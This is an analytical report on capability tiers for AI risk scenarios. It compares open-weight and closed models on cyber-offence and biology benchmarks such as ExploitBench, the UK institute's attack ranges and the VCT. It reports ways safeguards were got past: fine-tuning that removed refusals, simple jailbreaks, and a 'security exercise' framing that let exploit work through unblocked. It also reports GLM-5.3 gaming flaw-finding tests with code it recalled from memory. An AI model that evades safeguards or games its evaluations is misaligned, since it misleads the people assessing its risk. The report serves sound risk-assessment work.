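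Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) places that model at the lower of the company's two thresholds. Two months later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold can be weak. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" make weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon become impossible to rule out that a model had crossed its next threshold.

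The coder therefore needs a third value, "not ruled out", between "passed" and "not passed". Astra had that status for 25 days. Coding it as "not passed" would make a tier look safer than the evidence supports, and coding it as "passed" would treat a gap in testing as evidence of the capability.

Google DeepMind's levels are harder to check. Expected harm depends on the number of attackers and the quality of the defences as well as on the model, and the company estimates it using its own scenarios. An outsider can record the company's verdict but has little basis for disputing it.

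The Shanghai institute's approach has the advantage of applying one set of tests to models from many developers, while companies mostly rate their own. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 open-weight and closed models from seven developers and placed each in a green, yellow or red zone. In July 2025 no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biology. The February 2026 update of the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers cyber but not biology, so a coder who relied on this series would have no biological value newer than July 2025.

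Even a clear pass does not show that an attack has become easy. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold, shared by the industry body's members, for help that reduces the expertise, resources or time low-skill people need. The Forum says such help may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory or cannot obtain dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

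Policies also change, so a coder should record the version along with the level. OpenAI's levels date from April 2025, and the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. If "High" meant something different in 2027, a model could appear to move between tiers because the definition had changed.

### Relative and absolute tiers

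If the best model has ability *F*(*t*) at date *t* and open-weight models lag by *L*, their ability is *F*(*t* − *L*). A relative tier, defined by distance from the frontier, depends only on *L*, while an absolute tier, defined by a fixed threshold *T*, depends on whether *F*(*t* − *L*) has reached *T*.

Suppose that *L* is always four months, and take OpenAI's models as the frontier for the sake of the example:

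- On 15 August 2025, open-weight models match the frontier of 15 April 2025. On that April day, OpenAI published its current framework, with the judgement that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking.
- On 3 January 2027, open-weight models match the frontier of 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

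The relative tier is "four months" on both dates, but the absolute tier changes from what OpenAI assessed as no serious danger to Critical. The real lag on cyber is probably longer than four months. With a lag of six to seven months, which Epoch AI estimated in October, the second date would move to March or April 2027.

A relative measure is still useful for judging how much a new release adds to what people can already get. Tse and colleagues recommend the most scrutiny for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standard testing for those level with it, and lighter measures for those well behind. But closed frontier models have safeguards, so a model well behind Astra could still be the best hacking tool that a criminal can use freely. For a tier about misuse, a better baseline is the strongest model that the stated actor can already use without effective safeguards, which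 may be much weaker than the frontier.

An absolute tier, however, stops distinguishing one year from the next once open-weight models have passed its threshold. Tests can also become too easy, and OpenAI has retired the two it used to assess High capability in cyber because its models had come close to the maximum score. A scenario that runs to 2030 therefore needs several thresholds, including some that no model has reached.

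### Why open-weight models may cross a threshold sooner

In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model. Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly.

A developer can judge a closed model as it will run in practice, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. With an open-weight model, fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, can remove refusals and sometimes add skills. Testers should therefore measure the most that a capable attacker could get out of the weights. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when an attacker can get more than 60 points of help from it on an imaginary scale. A closed model with an underlying ability of 70 stays below the threshold if its safeguards limit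 the help to 40. An open-weight model that scores 55 on release crosses the threshold if fine-tuning raises its score to 65.

Releasing weights also makes a model available to every kind of attacker at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors who can match a developer's own team. Ordinary users may not know how to remove safeguards, but a professional team can do it and share the result. However, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A tier labelled "anyone can download it" may therefore, for a while, include models that only well-funded groups can use.

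The right threshold also depends on how well society can withstand attacks. Better software defences or screening of DNA orders would allow a higher threshold, and Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can also strengthen defenders. They do not estimate how much the threshold should change. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because it is stricter on Z.AI's own products than a single threshold for all models would be, but it rests mostly on reasoning about who can do what with the weights.

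Someone building tiers can accept this argument without lowering the threshold. The route of access already accounts for the lack of effective safeguards on downloaded models, so also lowering the threshold would count the same fact twice. It is simpler to keep one threshold for all models and test open-weight models after a serious attempt to remove their safeguards and fine-tune them for the task.

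### The case for each kind of tier

The main argument for dangerous-capability tiers is that harm depends on particular abilities. Studies cited by Tse and colleagues found that removing hazardous biology from the training data made models much harder to retrain for misuse and did not lower their performance on unrelated tasks. Two open-weight models could therefore have the same score on a general index, and fall in the same general-benchmark tier, although only one could help a would-be poisoner.

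The other argument is that companies and governments act on thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. When Astra approached Critical, OpenAI paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules, delayed parts of its development and limited access to its cyber functions. OpenAI (2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. No comparable rule applies when a model reaches 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A scenario that includes threshold crossings can therefore include the reactions to them.

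Defenders of general benchmarks can reply that thresholds are proxies too. OpenAI infers whether a novice could make a pathogen partly from written questions about laboratory problems, and its judgement about Critical cyber ability depends on how one reads "hardened". They can also argue that specific skills tend to arrive with general ones. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it reported large gains in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. If the two usually improve together, an index with data on well over a hundred models may be a better guide to hacking ability than a few judgements from the companies that sell the models.

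The first argument for general-benchmark tiers is that supply of data, which statistical linking keeps comparable from year to year. Dangerous-capability tests are not linked this way. OpenAI is retiring two of its three tests for Critical biology and adding three new ones, so the results in its next few system cards will not form a continuous series with the earlier ones.

General tiers also cover hazards that nobody has listed. OpenAI tracks three categories (biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI that improves itself), while the Shanghai researchers tested seven, including persuasion and collusion between AI agents. Any list will probably leave something out. A sharp rise in general ability would at least be a sign that new risks might have appeared.

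A general index can warn of an unlisted hazard only if that hazard grows with general ability, and nobody can check this for a hazard that nobody has described. The index also rises continually, so it doesn't show when to act. When biology results are missing, a blank in that column shows planners where testing is needed, whereas readers of the scenario may not notice the assumption behind a general score used instead.

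For hazards that people have already identified, the case for measuring specific capabilities seems stronger in principle, because even the defence of the general index is that it serves as a proxy for something else. For hazards no one has identified, we can only measure general ability. How much accuracy we lose by using the index as a proxy for hacking and biology capabilities depends on how closely each has tracked general ability so far.

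## How far has the ability to carry out cyberattacks spread?

A cyberattack usually involves finding a flaw in a piece of software, building an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants), and carrying out the attack, which can take dozens of steps on many machines. AI models improve at these tasks at different rates, so a single tier for "hacking" can hide large differences. Tests published in 2026 suggest that open-weight models came closest to the frontier at finding flaws and stayed furthest behind on long attacks, though the evidence on finding flaws is thin. The frontier in these tests includes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected users, but not models that developers kept entirely to themselves.

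### The UK study

UK AISI has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026. The comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt.

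GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models four months earlier. Its success rate was similar to theirs at all four difficulty levels, although eight expert tasks are too few for a precise comparison at the highest level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated break-in described earlier. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months before GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than seven months, compared with five on the short tasks.

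UK AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, because the record of steps looks the same whether the model doesn't know how to do the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But GLM-5.2 matched only closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The study shows how quickly open-weight models caught up with the frontier before those jumps, and the institute does not predict that they will match the jumps as quickly.

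### Finding flaws

The security company Semgrep tested how well models find one common flaw, in which a website shows users other people's records because it does not check who is asking. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of real flaws a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two setups of Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding tool, scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, which uses a workflow designed for the task, scored 53% to 61%.

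A test by another company, Graphistry, had similar results. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, as many as some closed setups, while Graphistry's own software running Claude Opus solved 35. In both tests, the specialised software around a model seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the model was open or closed. Both companies were measuring their own products, so there is reason for some caution about the size of the advantage.

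Finding unknown flaws in real products is harder. Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, tests models on open-ended research tasks with real targets. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 wrote its own tools and investigated odd behaviour in the targets but solved none of the tasks. Kimi K3 made progress on them a few weeks later but also solved none.

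Models can also score too high on tests of finding flaws if they remember the original code, because it helps them see what has changed. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, Z.AI's successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so scores for both open-weight and closed models may be too high. Nobody has measured how this affects the gap between them.

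### Building exploits

The best evidence on exploits comes from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it does not have to find the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. A program runs the exploit and checks which of 16 abilities it gives the attacker, ranging from crashing V8 to reading and changing its memory to running any code. The score is the share of the 16 abilities that a model achieves, averaged over the tasks.

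Several institutes have run ExploitBench in slightly different ways:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | – | – | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | 32% | – | – | – |
| CAISI, September, best of three attempts | – | – | about 61% | – | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October, one attempt | 21.0% | – | 52.1% | 32.6% | – |

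It is safest to compare scores within a row, because the same model can have different scores. GLM-5.2 has three here with the same weights, and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% in one test and 32.6% in another.

On CAISI's second cyber test, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Opus 4.8 48%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, far behind Mythos Preview. Closed models also differ from one another by skill, so which model leads in cyber depends on the test. When CAISI combined these results with those from two older tests, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, as it did on UK AISI's short tasks.

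Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 in July but never reached the highest level, which GLM-5.3 reached within weeks. The Japanese institute's test groups the 16 abilities into five levels, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks, and on seven of those its exploit could run any code. Opus 4.8 reached the highest level once and GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 also reached at least the middle level on 31 of the 41 tasks, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and five for GLM-5.2.

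This changes the tier of exploit writing. Judged by the top rung, only the developers of closed models and their customers had the ability in July. After Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that succeeds on about one task in six. On 2 October, the same institute published its conclusion from an earlier test of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It published the new results on 30 October. Because GLM-5.3 was already available when the first report appeared, a coder who relied on that report would have assigned an outdated tier.

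In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) go further and say GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the kind that Mythos Preview introduced in April. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but the scores partly support their claim. Mythos Preview scored 57%, and GLM-5.3's two scores are 52% and 61%, which would mean a lag of about four months on this test. However, GLM-5.3 is still well short on the hardest part of the joint UK and US test, full code execution. It achieved this on seven tasks, while the most capable closed models had averaged 20.

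#### The Firefox study

ExploitBench uses old flaws in one component. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on a complete, current product. Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. They asked whether the model could use the published fixes to attack people who did not have them yet.

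GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything beyond loading the page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The team told the model that the work was a security exercise, and neither Z.AI nor any other company hosting the model blocked it. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a flaw that nobody had made public. The team reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

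The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, though an attacker who kept going would pay only $1,000 for each new version. A similar amount spent on Chrome produced no working attack. The team does not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

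The study matters more for a tier than another benchmark score would, because it shows a downloadable model attacking software that about 200 million people use, at a price a small criminal group could afford. This falls short of the earlier example of a cyber tier, which required a complete attack on a well-defended network, but reading files from one visitor's computer can be the first step in such an attack.

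### Completing long attacks

In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the range once, which four closed models had already done. From that run, the institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone first gives it access to the network.

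One success in ten attempts is a weak basis for estimating a success rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. The difference in average steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 is behind, because every run contributes to it.

Irregular measures the same skill with CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios in simulated networks. Its results for three open-weight models, all released within about two months, show rapid change:

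- GLM-5.2 (June) completed no scenario. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in and then failed to build on it.
- Kimi K3 (July) was the first open-weight model to complete one, as Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports.
- GLM-5.3 (August) completed three of 13 at least once each. In these runs it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts when they failed, and got to the target data.

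At the end of 2025, every model that Irregular had publicly evaluated scored zero on this test. According to Pogorelec, closed models began to make progress on it with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Kimi K3 followed in mid-July, a lag of about seven months, which is close to UK AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 on the range. But matching the first success is a much lower bar than Astra's nine of ten long scenarios.

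Irregular considers sustained execution the main weakness of the open-weight models. It rated GLM-5.2's technical skill on short tasks as similar to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all three closed models did better on the long scenarios. Testing only short tasks would have placed GLM-5.2 in the same tier as those three.

### How the lags compare

The table collects the lags, all of them for cyber only.

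| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, range | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, length of task | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Irregular, first completed long scenario | Kimi K3 | about 7 months |
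| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that models' time horizons for hacking have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models also lag closed ones by 5.7 months, so on that trend an open model can handle attacks about half as long as the best closed model can at the same time.

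Epoch AI bases its estimate on its cyber index, on which GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models (Lee and Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The result seems odd at first, because GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than the other GLM model but has the longer lag.

Part of the answer may be the starting date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open-weight model "today", in late October, with closed models from six to seven months earlier, in March or April 2026. GLM-5.3 had been out for two months by late October, so the lag at its release would have been four to five months. The timing of closed models' progress may also matter. After a sudden jump like the one in April, the lag grows until an open-weight model makes the same jump. GLM-5.2 may have looked close in June because it matched closed models from February,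 just before the jump.

These explanations are guesses, and the tests also differ in content. The table supports a lag of roughly four to seven months in 2026, with the longer lags on long attacks. The lags on general indexes come from other models and dates, so subtracting them from the lags in the table would not give a reliable difference. The table also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out too late for these tests. Ament and colleagues noted that its developer's early figures suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

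### How budget and setup change the gap

Tests limit how many tokens a model may use, but attackers can exceed that limit. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at 5.7 months per doubling, which is longer than the open models' lag.

A larger token budget may not close the gap between open-weight and closed models, because both may improve if both get the extra tokens. UK AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a fuller set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. The gap shrinks only if an attacker gives an open-weight model more tokens than the testers gave the closed one, and the open-weight model can make use of them. Lyptus's figure is for a closed model, so it does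 not show whether open-weight models can.

Price makes such spending easier. UK AISI estimated the cost of a full range run at the developers' advertised prices, as well as the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Cost per shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
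| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra runs help if failures are partly a matter of luck, as they seem to be for Kimi K3 on the range, but much less if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. These prices are for a hosted service, and someone who runs the weights privately pays for hardware instead.

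The same pattern appears in the Japanese test. GLM-5.3 needed more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the lowest level of an exploit, 11.3 million on average, but at list prices it cost $3.70 and Opus 4.8 cost $7.26. All 41 tasks cost $679, or about $85 for each of the eight that reached the highest level.

Setup can matter even more than budget. On the Japanese institute's first try, GLM-5.3 looked worse at exploits than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scoring 0.61 points out of 16 to GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the scoring program on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that control how the model's earlier reasoning is kept and passed back to it, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

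The institute does not know which setting made the difference. It warns that a model may have an ability that a test under one set of conditions fails to find, because an attacker with the weights can change the tools, information and instructions. UK AISI, which did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, also thinks it slightly underestimated them. Such underestimates make the lag look longer than it is.

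### What the tests leave out

#### Defenders

"The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI also note that its designers built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. The model starts inside the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in.

The lack of defenders in the tests affects the gap between models as well as their absolute scores. Kimi K3 completed the range in 10% of its attempts and the best closed models in about 65%. If failures go unnoticed, an attacker can keep trying with either kind of model until one attempt works. But the chances of success stay at 10% and about 65% if the first failed attempt alerts defenders and ends the attack. A tier that assumes unlimited attempts will therefore count long attacks as publicly available sooner than one that assumes an alert defender. The published tests cover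 only the case where failures go unnoticed, and they do not measure how easily defenders could detect each model.

ExploitBench tests exploits against V8 alone, but a real browser surrounds V8 with further protections, including a sandbox that limits what a hijacked component can reach. Running code in V8 therefore does not give an attacker control of the computer. The flaws in the benchmark are also public, so a model may have seen analyses of them, or even exploits, during training. The Firefox study partly avoids this problem by using fixes that had just appeared.

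#### Safeguards

CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are the filters and other controls around a model. In CAISI's test, both closed and open-weight models kept the refusals they had learned in training, and CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with those refusals removed. So the published gap compares what a closed model's developer has with what anyone can download, and leaves out what an ordinary customer of the closed model gets.

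The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. For an attacker with an ordinary account who could not get around the refusals, GLM-5.2 was more useful than Opus 4.7, however far it lagged in underlying ability.

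Open-weight models have some safeguards, but these depend on how someone words the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious questions CAISI sent it but none of the ten exploit-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks and never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's, so the Claude result deserves more doubt than the GLM-5.3 result, which agrees with findings from Epoch AI's team and Irregular. Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get around those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

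Public evidence of real attacks with open-weight models is scarce. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model, so this case does not establish that the attackers used open weights. The Japanese institute mentions a clearer case, in which attackers installed an open-weight model on a cloud system they had taken over. Neither account shows how much the model added to what the attackers could already do.

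## How far has the ability to help with biological weapons spread?

Testers can check whether an AI model can break into a simulated network, but nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so the evidence is indirect. People also use "biological capability" to mean at least three things: answering questions about hazardous biology, solving practical laboratory problems such as why an experiment failed, and improving what a person achieves at the laboratory bench. OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a novice can achieve with a model's help, but nearly all published scores come from written questions.

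The best closed models now score almost three times as high as expert virologists on written questions about virology problems. There is much less evidence about open-weight models' biological abilities than about their hacking abilities, too little to estimate reliably how many months they lag behind closed models.

### What the written tests measure

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk. Three public tests appeared most often.

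The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields including biology and chemistry. Its designers built it to help develop methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous information. Ho and Berg think many of its questions read like a science quiz.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology, with tasks such as reading figures and working with genetic sequences. In the part called ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that the test writers put into a published laboratory procedure.

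The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many with an image. SecureBio and its partners built it with 57 virologists, who drew on problems from their own experiments and tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. The test covers mainly methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out openly hazardous material.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the VCT, compares experts and models on several tests as of April 2025. The table also includes the VCT scores reported earlier.

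| Test | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 60% | o1, about 87% |
| ProtocolQA | 79% | o3, 78% |
| BioLP-bench (a harder test on laboratory procedures) | 38% | o4-mini, 34% |
| VCT | 22% | o3, 44% |

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about weapons risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. The VCT tests tacit knowledge that would be useful for work with animal pathogens, while LAB-Bench relies on published information about biology in general and WMDP on textbook facts. They also doubt that the artificial errors in LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA resemble real ones, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on WMDP and LAB-Bench, but not on the VCT.

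This is a good argument for preferring the VCT to the other two, but a high VCT score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Ho and Berg acknowledge that a low score on such tests is stronger evidence than a high one. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add much, because the tests leave out most of the difficulties of real laboratory work.

A model can match experts on multiple-choice questions and still trail them when it has to write its own answers. OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA that requires written answers. A panel of experts scored 54% on it, while GPT-5.3 Codex, which is much newer than o3, scored 43.8%.

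### How far the frontier has moved

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests and found that the best score on the text-only part of the VCT had more than quadrupled in three years. Scores on the full test have kept rising since then:

| | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | about 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
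| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (pre-release) | November 2026 | about 61% |

The newest figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which also places Claude Opus 5.5 near the top. GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on VCT-v2, a revision that is harder to pass using shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain its score. In 2025, people often described models by the share of experts they beat, which was 53% for GPT-4o and 95% for o3. That measure is no longer useful because GPT-5.5 beat every expert who took the test.

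Progress was uneven within biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and slightly higher on a test about specific human pathogens, but lower on a test of molecular biology methods and a test of very specialised knowledge. A tier based on only one of these four tests could show a gain or a loss, depending on which test it used.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its main scores, so the scores measure a model's knowledge rather than the help a customer can get from it. Excluding refusals can also bias the scores. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogens test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may not have been typical. A coder should ignore scores with refusal rates that high.

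### Which questions still tell models apart

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, applied item response theory to biology tests. It found that many tasks no longer separate models, though a smaller set still does. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

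Questions that a model almost always answers correctly reveal little about its ability. In the simple version of the method that CAISI uses, the information from an answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of answering correctly. This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.02 at *p* = 0.98, so a tester would need about 13 of the easy questions to learn as much as from one that the model gets right half the time.

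An average over all questions can also hide a large change. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. An old model gets 98% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, and a new model gets 99% and 50%. The overall score rises only from 82% to 89%, even though the new model gets two and a half times as many hard questions right. If the hard questions are the ones that matter for weapons, a tier based on the average would miss most of the change. However, Ellison and colleagues describe the link between the hard tasks and real-world risk as theoretical.

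SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index deals with some of these problems. It combines more than a dozen measures using the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and SecureBio runs every model with the same settings. A coder could use it to calculate a lag for biology in the way shown earlier for Kimi K2.6. But the index has the same main weakness as the written tests it combines, which is that they do not test laboratory work.

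### Open-weight models

#### The gpt-oss study

The most detailed public evidence is from 2025. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss that August, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars retraining it.

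The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. Then they trained it on biology questions and on using a web browser. The effect was largest on a test requiring long written answers about hazardous biology, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the retrained model beat the expert baseline. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

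The table compares the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
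| Troubleshooting | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a little to the biological help available from open-weight models but would not advance the frontier much. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it is more credible because the team retrained only gpt-oss. The table therefore probably understates what an attacker could get out of the other open-weight models and overstates gpt-oss's advantage over them. Zhang, who proposed the six attributes for describing attackers, puts the gap between gpt-oss and o3 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at only 1.2 percentage points.

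The study also tested whether more computing at the time of use would help, by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer. The scores did not improve. In hacking, however, a larger computing budget let at least one closed model complete longer tasks. A coder may therefore need to worry less about the testers' budget for question-and-answer tests in biology than for hacking tests, but the study tried only one way of spending the budget, so the evidence is weak.

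#### Can anyone put the lag in months?

The gpt-oss study's results allow a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lagged, though the study does not give one itself. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August. The two were level on SecureBio's tests, which would put open-weight models about four months behind. On most of OpenAI's own tests o3 was still ahead, which implies a longer lag. Both estimates use a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI's own specialists had retrained, so the lag was longer for the version people could download, at least on questions it refused.

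DeepSeek R1's gap of 3 to 5 points has to be converted into time. The best VCT score among the OpenAI models above rose by about 8 points in the year after o3, and at that pace the gap equals four to seven months. Between April and November 2026 the best score rose by about 9 points in seven months, which would make the gap only two to four months. The conversion also assumes that scores on SecureBio's other three tests rise as fast as VCT scores. The resulting estimate of two to seven months is too imprecise to place the model on either side of a four-month tier boundary.

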